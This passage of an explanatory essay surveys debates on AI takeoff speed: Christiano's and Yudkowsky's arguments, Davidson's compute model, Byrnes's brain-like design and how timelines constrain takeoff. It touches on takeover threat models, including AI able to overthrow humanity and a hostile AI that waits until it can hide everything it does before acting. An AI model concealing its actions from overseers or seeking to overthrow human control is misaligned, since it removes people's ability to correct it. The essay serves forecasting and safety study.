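# How the gap between predecessor systems and transformative AI bears on takeoff speed

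## What the gap, the timeline and takeoff speed are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some researchers define the term more precisely by economic growth, and Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) suggests a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate. Others define it by the automation of nearly all cognitive work. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or another named milestone, will arrive.

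Two people can share a timeline for transformative AI and still disagree about how it will arrive. Suppose both expect it in 2032. One thinks that by 2031 AI will already do much of the world's office work and research, and that the economy will be growing faster than it ever has. The other thinks 2031 will look much like 2026, with AI a large industry and growth at its usual 3% or so, until a new system transforms the world within months. They disagree about the predecessor systems, meaning the AI that exists before transformative AI, especially in the last few years before it. Takeoff is gradual if AI has large effects well before it becomes transformative, and sudden if those effects come only at about that point.

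The gap is the distance between predecessor systems and transformative AI. It has no natural unit. One can measure it in capability, training computation, economic effect or calendar time, and a gap that is small on one measure can be huge on another. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), a post from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk as a network of linked hypotheses, gives a deliberately cartoonish example. A developer scales up a language model, and its accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. If the larger model can plan a year ahead and the smaller one only a day, the larger model could run a company, while the smaller one could do little more than write news articles. Economic value would then jump even though the test score stayed on trend.

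Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from one stated level of capability or impact to a much higher one. Davidson distinguishes capability from impact because either can rise faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most industries for decades, so that capability rises quickly and impact slowly. Or adoption might get easier as systems improve, and then impact would rise faster than capability did.

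Timelines are similarly ambiguous, because two forecasts that give the same year may be about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people now count down to, including an AI system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

The debate goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question before thousands of blog readers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building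 on one another's work, while Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself until nobody could control it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond humanity's combined intellect. AI Impacts, a research group, summarizes his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shifted the debate to the period before anyone builds powerful general AI. He thought the real disagreement was about what happens in that period, and expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by the end of it.

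### Four meanings of "fast takeoff"

After half a century of discussion, the vocabulary was inconsistent. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen definitions, several of them incompatible. Most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish four ideas.

People sometimes use "fast takeoff" to mean a discontinuity, a single advance that puts some measure of AI far above its past trend. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier pace, so an advance equal to ten years of that progress is a ten-year discontinuity. People may also mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of progress comes faster than the last. Others mean that the whole economy grows very fast once the technology has matured, or that one project gets far ahead of all the others.

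*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the positions of three well-known writers and a generic sceptic on each point. The reference level is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
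| Jump in capability around the reference level, leaving self-improvement aside? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Output doubles every few weeks or months | Output doubles over years or longer |
| Capability spread over many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

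Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion. Their disagreement about the gap is over whether there will also be a jump. People usually put Hanson in the "slow takeoff" camp, even though he expects the world economy's doubling time to fall from more than twenty years to months.

The four ideas affect one another. A jump in capability makes concentration likely, since some project has to get there before the rest. But concentration doesn't require a jump. In *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki table of the same kind, the row for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has no discontinuity and large changes to the world beforehand. A single project can still get massively ahead in that scenario, for instance by turning a small lead into a large one.

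### Continuous progress can still be very fast

AI progress can leave little time even without a discontinuity. Davidson gave an example in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model.

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough chips to run a great many copies. Davidson took an outside estimate of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4's training and assumed that the training lasted four months, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The model would need about 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so the same chips could produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. If each of the next two generations had ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before, the chips used to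 train the second could run tens of millions of tasks at once.

Suppose this later model is as good at AI research as the company's average researcher, with each token worth a tenth of a second of that person's thought. The company's research staff would grow from hundreds to the equivalent of tens of millions. Davidson's best guess was that AI could then go from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity in under a year, with no break in the trend and with less capable systems already speeding up progress beforehand.

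The arithmetic about copies is fairly safe given its assumptions. Davidson calls it hard to know how much faster research would go with 100,000 times the staff, and companies could also decide not to use their AI this way. But the example shows that whether progress is continuous and how fast it goes are separate questions. Christiano's views are another example. According to the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

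This is also why "gradual" and "sudden" are better words than "slow" and "fast". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complains that newcomers hear "slow takeoff" as a prediction that AI will take longer to arrive. With a gradual takeoff, AI may well arrive sooner, because useful predecessors help to build their successors.

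### Christiano's test

Christiano stated the gradual view in a testable form. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

A doubling of output over four years is growth of about 19% a year (the fourth root of 2 is 1.19), and a doubling in one year is 100%. An eight-year doubling is about 9% a year and a two-year doubling about 41%. The test is therefore whether the world economy spends several years growing at rates unseen in modern times before it reaches the much higher rates of a one- or two-year doubling. Barnett points out that the test also allows a third answer, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

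Davidson turns the test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. Christiano guessed in 2017 that the ratio would be about 2 throughout. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then a run slightly below 2, with a better than 20% chance of at least one above 8. Every doubling of world output since 1913 has had a ratio below 2. AI Impacts finds that the only times output doubled without having already doubled over a period four times as long were before 3000 BC, where the estimates are very rough.

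A takeoff can pass the test and still be very fast. The LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays flat, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1% of human output. The economy grows by about 2% in the first of those four years, then 7%, 20% and 50%, and then it doubles. The four years multiply output by 1.98, and any ordinary growth in human output would take that past a doubling. This takeoff is gradual by Christiano's definition, although annual growth goes from normal to 100% in about five years.

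If AI output grows tenfold a year, takeoff is sudden instead. The one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and AI has added only about 12% to the economy over the previous four years. So under perfect substitution, the threshold between gradual and sudden takeoff is AI output growth of about threefold a year.

### Why output may be the wrong thing to measure

Kokotajlo objects that economic output is only loosely tied to the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks people worried about AI should care about that point instead. AI capabilities cause both output growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different capabilities and follow them with different delays.

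The point of no return could come first, for several reasons. Speeding up the world economy means replacing a great deal of human labour, so the AI has to be cheaper than people, and someone has to design, test and build new products and factories. Steering a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. Political and military skills might also be easier for AI to acquire than the full range of economic ones.

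Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which the test gives the wrong answer, one in each direction. In the first, AI products take years to spread. By the time truly dangerous AI exists, everyone is alarmed, many projects are competing and there have been many smaller failures to learn from, which is what people hope for from a gradual takeoff. But the accumulated technology reaches the economy all at once and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the test returns "sudden". In the second, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy for some time. Output therefore still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the test returns "gradual".

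Kokotajlo's historical precedent for this is less convincing. European powers controlled most of the Americas and the world's oceans by 1700, well before world output accelerated sharply. But Britain's population, a crude stand-in for its economy at the time, grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, both fast by the standards of earlier history. Someone watching the leading country rather than the world would have had some warning, and Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supports the argument less than it had seemed to.

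The general objection still holds. Davidson accepts much of it and adds that physical bottlenecks can keep progress from showing up in output. In the report's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Output is still a useful measure of impact because it tracks military power and productive capacity reasonably well, but it may lag behind dangerous capabilities.

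### Measuring between milestones

The alternative is to choose two levels of capability and measure the time between them. Davidson's main measure runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that using the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. As Davidson admits, nobody can measure such a percentage directly from existing data, so it is mainly useful as a quantity in a model.

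The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, uses milestones closer to decisions that a company might face. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time from SAR to TED-AI is one measure of takeoff speed.

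Where a measure of takeoff speed starts matters a lot. Bostrom's starts at about human level, and the one from SAR to TED-AI starts when AI can already replace the best human researchers, so neither covers the earlier years in which weaker systems may or may not change the world. Davidson's starts early enough to include those years.

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring takeoff outside the AI systems, by the speed of progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The unit is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that happen in each calendar year. Cotra holds the timeline fixed by assuming that AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028, then compares what different people expect to follow. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely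 changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop takes years because it needs automated factories and chip production as well as software, and people outside the AI companies see physical signs of it before the fully automated scientist exists. Cotra suspects that many sceptics accept a similarly early date but expect research to go only modestly faster, or merely to keep up its old pace.

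## Arguments about whether the last predecessors will be nearly as useful

Christiano's reason for expecting weaker AI to transform the world first comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody builds it first.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would have nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power.
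3. AI therefore has very large effects before anyone builds an extremely capable one.

The argument gives the order of events but not the time between them. The slightly worse AI could come five years or five days before the better one, and a five-day gap would hardly make takeoff gradual. Christiano uses investors' incentives to argue for a longer gap. Suppose a company can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that would transform the world, and then made enormous profits for six months. Investors therefore have a strong reason to fund the weaker system as soon as it is possible. The same reasoning applies to the system before it, and so on back to AI of quite modest value.

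Christiano also argues that developers want useful systems at every stage and will accept a slower or more expensive AI if it is more useful. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so he doesn't treat the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a guide to how useful weak AI will be.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then debated it directly. They agree that some weaker system always comes first, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, and that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. As examples, he says that no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas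 and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano replied that the argument is about what systems can do, not about shares of the technology. If the final AI can improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and that one would have set off the explosion. This claim is clearer but also stronger. Worse versions are easier to build, but that doesn't guarantee that a system with nearly the same abilities existed years before.

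Yudkowsky's best example is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier, the pile was almost able to sustain one, but its output was negligible. Its output depends on the multiplication factor, which is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. At a factor of 0.999, a population of neutrons almost disappears after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the population grows to about 22,000 times its original size over the same number of generations.

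A nuclear pile below the critical threshold, though, has only its own neutrons to keep the reaction going. Human researchers improve AI every year whether or not it can improve itself, so AI's own contribution to research adds to progress already under way. Christiano expects progress to speed up fairly quickly once that contribution overtakes the human one, and guesses that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

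The Wright brothers' aeroplane is a weaker example. Yudkowsky is right that their prototypes weren't machines that flew 80% slower, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) points out that the first aeroplane did not go very far, fast or high. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all cognitive tasks.) The aeroplane crossed an engineering threshold but was not immediately much use to anyone. A new technology can start high on some measure, such as the first plane's forty-foot width, but AI Impacts doubts that this happens on measures people care about. If the first AGI had some new trait that could revolutionise the economy, older measures such as the ability to turn resources into profit would have to jump too.

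Yudkowsky's third case comes from AI itself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano explains the jump by saying that the best Go program now came from a large laboratory instead of individual programmers, and he adds that it still amounted to only "a few years" of earlier progress. Such a jump is much harder in a field where many companies already spend heavily. Christiano conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field went from $100 billion of research spending in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

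Yudkowsky answered that even with heavy spending on AI in general, the decisive system might come from an obscure area of the field, where someone invests a billion dollars before anyone else has invested a hundred million. So AlphaGo is decent evidence that progress can jump in neglected areas, but it provides little evidence about an area in which the largest companies are competing.

### Jumps from the last component

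The last thing needed for transformative AI could be either hardware or software. If it is hardware, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the question as whether an AI with almost enough computing power is almost as capable as one with enough. If it is software, a large final step could come about in several ways.

The last step might supply a missing gear, a component without which the rest of the system is of little use. The most likely example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. Someone who had done 99% of the work would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities, because emulation copies a finished machine. Similarly, someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in, even though the people who developed steam engines had cruder working ones all along.

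Most AI development is more like inventing an engine than copying one. Yudkowsky suggests that developers could still discover a crucial missing component, such as a training technique without which a system hardly works. Christiano accepts that this happens to individual projects all the time, but argues that it shouldn't happen to the best system in the field, because the leading projects have already made the large gains that were easy to find.

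Another possibility is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, so whoever finds it gets most of the benefit at once. In support of this, AI Impacts notes that evolution came upon human intelligence relatively quickly, and that the mental moves needed for Go may be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. But deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may already be the algorithm. If so, the remaining work is mostly accumulating hardware, which people usually expect to bring steady progress. AI Impacts finds the argument weak in any case, because society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare.

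*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* judges simplicity by counting paradigms and breakthroughs. It identifies three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. If at most two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs remain, the last one could account for a large part of the problem. If three to nine paradigms and ten to a hundred breakthroughs remain, the last is more likely to be an incremental improvement on AI that is already almost as useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has named four advances still to come, including cumulative learning and the ability to decide what to think about next, but each might be a series of breakthroughs.

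All this counting assumes that breakthroughs are of roughly equal size, and the history of language models suggests they aren't. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the key innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest comes from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group that did the research. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes identifies two such innovations, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

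A couple of breakthroughs therefore accounted for most of the progress, as someone expecting a sudden takeoff might have guessed. But their benefit grew over years as companies trained larger models. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2025, when huge data centres already existed, much more of the gain could have come at once. A late breakthrough is more dangerous in this respect than an early one of the same size.

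### Jumps in usefulness

Capability might rise smoothly while usefulness jumps, as when a slightly better boat is the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that extra investment should offset most of the jump in value at such a threshold. Suppose guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second than at just under, and existing guns manage only 100. Manufacturers who know this will put effort into a faster gun up to the point where it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed and price then both jump, so value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts finds some support in nuclear weapons, which were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

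The gun manufacturers know where the threshold is, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The expense in the example is also in making the gun, whereas much of the cost of an AI system comes before the first copy, so later copies can be cheap as well as valuable. Finally, to people attacked with a nuclear weapon, the jump in explosive power matters more than the weapon's steady cost-effectiveness, and the same may be true of dangerous AI.

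Yudkowsky favours examples of thresholds that investment doesn't obviously smooth out. An AI with hostile aims has reason to wait if it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but reason to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability changes its behaviour completely. Other thresholds come from law and bureaucracy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years, so AI might add almost nothing to output until it is powerful enough to get around the approval process. Christiano replied that AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Even if Yudkowsky is right about bureaucracy, the resulting gap would be in economic effect, and the last predecessors could still be very capable.

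Human ability is the threshold people mention most often. AI that can't quite compete with people might be worth little, while slightly better AI might be worth a great deal. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that how AI compares with them varies by task, so AI passes humans at many separate points. A related worry is that output will jump when the last human leaves a process, because that person was holding everything else back. Christiano expects that by then the remaining humans will be making modest improvements to the output and will no longer be a bottleneck. Yudkowsky did not think this described well how cars replaced horses or how humans stopped mattering in Go.

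The argument from uneven skills seems harder to dismiss. To replace a human driver, a car has to be good enough at every part of driving. By the time regulators allow it on the road, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety would jump when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. But AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts very fast but can't steer safely, a human driver has no way to use its speed.

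Millions of people make use of some of language models' strengths. They benefit less from the models' speed when somebody has to check the work, because the checking limits how fast the work gets done. An AI only slightly more reliable than its predecessor could therefore be much more useful if its work no longer needed checking. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a small gain in capability to have a large effect, although it would happen at different times in different jobs.

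AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump but can't create one, even if one AGI becomes millions within days of its completion. Davidson's arithmetic about GPT-4 suggests that a company could run that many copies. Companies can copy ordinary software on that scale too. If a company writes a better audio player, it can put the program on every computer in the world, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse audio player. AI Impacts' conclusion seems right, provided that companies were already running many copies of the weaker system.

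### A design unlike today's language models

All of these replies assume that the system just before transformative AI will be a worse version of the same kind of system. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) rejects this assumption. Language models come before transformative AI, but Byrnes expects transformative AI to use a very different, more brain-like design that nobody has yet worked out. Byrnes focuses less on AI improving itself than Yudkowsky does, and expects a sudden takeoff even without it.

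The main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes believes it runs more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain also have to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, and anyone who wants to can learn industrial design. An AI built on the same principles wouldn't need a separate research project for each industry. Byrnes's argument for this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is a modern version of the one-algorithm argument.

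Byrnes estimates that once the new design is doing anything impressive, it might need between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. This is far less than in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, where the same gap takes millions of person-years. He expects the gap to last between zero and two years, since a single training run might cover all of it. He also thinks training a system to human level might take only one gaming graphics card.

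Byrnes thinks so little work would remain because a brain-like system could not rely on imitation as language models do. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but dependent on what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and whatever stopped it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing anything impressive. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

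In this scenario, a slightly worse brain-like AI still comes first, as Christiano's argument requires, but it has almost no effect because language models are better at everything people want. The new design will get little money or attention until it outdoes language models at something, so its real predecessors are easy to overlook. But good language models also change the world more before the new design arrives, and Byrnes's argument depends on that earlier change staying fairly small.

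Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied by applying Christiano's argument to the new design. He argued that developers will have an incomplete version before the complete one, and that they can make up for its faults by combining it with language models and running it on enormous computers. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research. The early versions might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which took researchers many years to develop.

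Go doesn't support Byrnes's argument much either. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's computation moved it two to four standard deviations up the range of human players, so going from a skilled human to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. That may be a small increase for a company with a large data centre, but Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, and programs before AlphaZero already played quite well, partly by imitating people. If language models correspond to those earlier programs, as Byrnes suggested in the discussion that followed, they should automate a substantial share of human work before the new design appears. Byrnes called the analogy imperfect and doubted that adding imitation to a brain-like system would help, because a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and a reflex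 to repeat it would only get in the way.

They also disagree about how long it takes to make a new design efficient. Greenblatt expects a long series of improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that researchers usually get close to the limit quickly, and that apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. A program called nanochat now matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold reduction into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. A brain-like system would depend much less on data, so the factor of 8 would mostly not apply. Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and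 leaving out the transformer weakens the argument, since it is the closest precedent for the kind of change Byrnes predicts.

Language models have improved a good deal since the original post. In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that "plateau" had been the wrong word for their future, and admitted some surprise at what they could do. Byrnes still expected them to struggle in areas no human had explored. The 2025 post had predicted that language models would remain everyday research tools, like search engines, and would not discover the new design by themselves. If they did discover it, they would be very useful predecessors.

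Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expressing doubts similar to Byrnes's about whether language models are enough. But takeoff need not be sudden even if a new design is needed. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that companies will turn to a new design only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue from wherever they stopped, at about the same rate. In that case, the last language models would be close to their successors in capability, however different the design. However, Alexander also expects any company willing to bet on the new design to give it enormous computing power almost immediately, and it is less clear why progress would continue at the same rate after that.

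### The factual questions

| Argument | What it turns on |
| --- | --- |
| Christiano's "slightly worse AI" | Do systems with slightly less capability have only slightly less effect, and do they come years earlier? |
| Yudkowsky's reply | Will the decisive advance come from the heavily funded part of AI research or from a neglected corner? |
| Missing gear | Will developers have working versions along the way, or will they copy a finished design such as the brain? |
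| One algorithm | Is intelligence simpler than most inventions, and do simple inventions tend to cause jumps? |
| Few breakthroughs | How much would the next breakthrough add at the scale of computation companies already have? |
| Payoff thresholds | Can developers see a valuable threshold coming and spend their way to it early? |
| Competing with humans | How much extra computation does it take to go from a weak human performance to the best? |
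| Uneven skills | How much of an AI's strength can people use while it still needs their help? |
| Copying | How good is the software that the new copies replace? |
| Byrnes's brain-like design | How much research separates the first such system to outdo language models from superintelligence? |

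## How a timeline and a takeoff speed constrain each other

If the last predecessors to AGI are useful, people will use them for AI research among other things, and AGI should then arrive sooner. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* makes this argument and credits Christiano with the idea. It compares a gradual and a sudden path with the same AGI difficulty, meaning the total research progress needed to reach AGI. On the gradual path, AI speeds up research directly. It also earns money, which attracts investment, researchers and chips, and as it takes over jobs it frees more people to work on AI. On the sudden path none of this happens until the end, so people have to make the progress without AI's help.

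For example, let x be the share of the needed progress already made, and t the time in years. If AI gives no help until the end, dx/dt = 0.1 and AGI takes 10 years. Now suppose the help grows with progress, so that dx/dt = 0.1(1 + x). Research then runs at 1.5 times its original speed at the halfway point and at twice that speed by the end. The solution is x = e^(0.1t) − 1, so AGI arrives after 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 years. Gradual help therefore brings AGI about three years sooner and also shortens the second half of the progress from 5 years to about 2.9.

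This path counts as gradual, even though its last stretch is the quicker one, because takeoff speed depends on when AI starts to matter. Suppose we measure takeoff from the point when AI makes research 20% faster. The gradual path reaches that point after 1.8 years and then has 5.1 years of increasingly useful AI before AGI, while the other path has no such period.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, reports a similar trade-off from a much more detailed model. With AGI difficulty held constant, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%. A simple case gives the same ratio. Suppose AGI needs ten years of research at the human pace, and research runs 2.5 times faster once useful AI exists. If useful AI exists for the last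 two years before AGI, five years' work gets done in those two years, and AGI takes seven years in total instead of the ten it would take without useful AI.

The effect appears in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. When its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced an earlier model, the predicted date for an AI that outdoes a company's best programmers moved about five years later. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then.

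### What stays the same on both paths

The essay's original title left out AGI difficulty, and a commenter objected that two such scenarios differ in so many ways that "all else being equal" has no clear meaning. The effect of useful predecessors depends on what is held equal. If total research effort, including the work AI does, is the same on both paths, they make no difference by construction. If only human effort is the same, AI's work adds to it and brings AGI forward. If people keep the same rules for allocating resources, funders will also respond to profitable AI by spending more, which brings AGI forward further.

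Another commenter constructed a case with the opposite result. Suppose AI with half of AGI's difficulty arrives in year 10 on both paths. On the sudden path, AGI follows at once. On the gradual path, AGI would arrive in year 15 without AI's help, but early systems bring it forward to the middle of year 12, which is still later than on the sudden path. However, without AI's help, the sudden path takes 10 years of research and the gradual path takes 15, so they don't have the same difficulty in the sense used here. The case works only if difficulty means something like how capable the system is, rather than how much research it takes to build.

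Stefan Schubert raised a simpler case, in which AGI arrives tomorrow after a sudden takeoff and a gradual takeoff could hardly have produced it sooner. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the two scenarios differ in how hard AGI is to build, since researchers already know enough to build it in the first but not in the second. If AGI were as easy to build as in the first scenario and takeoff had been gradual, useful AI would have appeared years ago and AGI would already be here. The rule therefore compares whole histories, whereas a forecaster today already knows how useful AI has been so far and can vary only the rest of the path.

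The objection about saturated investment is harder to answer. If the field on the sudden path already has all the resources it can use, extra money from useful predecessors doesn't speed up progress, and both paths take ten years. But this removes the whole effect only if adding AI systems that do research is as useless as adding money, and a field short of good ideas could still benefit from AI that produces them.

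Judging the two paths by economic output can also mislead. If research is going very fast, a company may not bother to sell its current model, because a better one is months away. Slow progress gives it more reason to turn existing models into products. So a path on which AI is very useful to researchers could still look sudden in economic statistics.

If difficulty is defined as the total research AGI requires, then it is close to a truism, as one commenter complained, that faster progress beforehand means AGI arrives earlier. The uncertain part is how much AI speeds up research, and whether that brings AGI forward by months or years.

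### Why forecasts often go the other way

Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from the present. The two sides can't assume the same date for when superintelligence becomes reachable, because that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence improves. In the graph Yudkowsky considers correct, the "slow" line begins to rise only a little before the "fast" one peaks, and reaches a high level later.

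Christiano compares cases where AGI is equally difficult but its predecessors differ in usefulness. Yudkowsky compares people who disagree about how difficult AGI is, which affects both when they expect it and how fast they expect takeoff to be. Someone who thinks every small improvement in AI is hard to get will expect AGI to come late and gradually, while someone who thinks explosive growth needs only modest capabilities will expect AGI early, before AI is useful enough to spread through the economy.

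Davidson finds the same pattern and says the distance between the 20% and 100% levels is probably the biggest determinant of takeoff speed. If AGI is easy to build, that distance can't be very large. When Davidson assumes that training AGI takes about 100,000 times less computation than in the main estimate, the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years rises from about 50% to 70%.

A short timeline also limits how long takeoff can last. If AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks doesn't exist yet and AGI is three years away, takeoff measured between those two points will last less than three years. Someone who thinks AGI is easy to reach can still combine a short timeline with a slow takeoff by choosing a later end point that they think is hard to reach, as the sceptics Cotra describes do with physical technology.

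Early dates and fast takeoffs also go together in the AI Futures Project's simulations. The key quantity is how quickly AI's boost to research doubles once AI does all the research, counting only improvements in its judgement about which experiments to run. Each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where the superhuman programmer arrives in 2027. This is partly because some assumptions make AI more helpful both before and after that milestone. But the modellers also assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research judgement, so they partly built in the correlation.

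Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't sure the correlation between later AGI and slower takeoff is right. If AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will be available by then, and the first methods to work will probably use it inefficiently. Kokotajlo's intuition is that takeoff could then be extremely fast.

### Hardware that piles up

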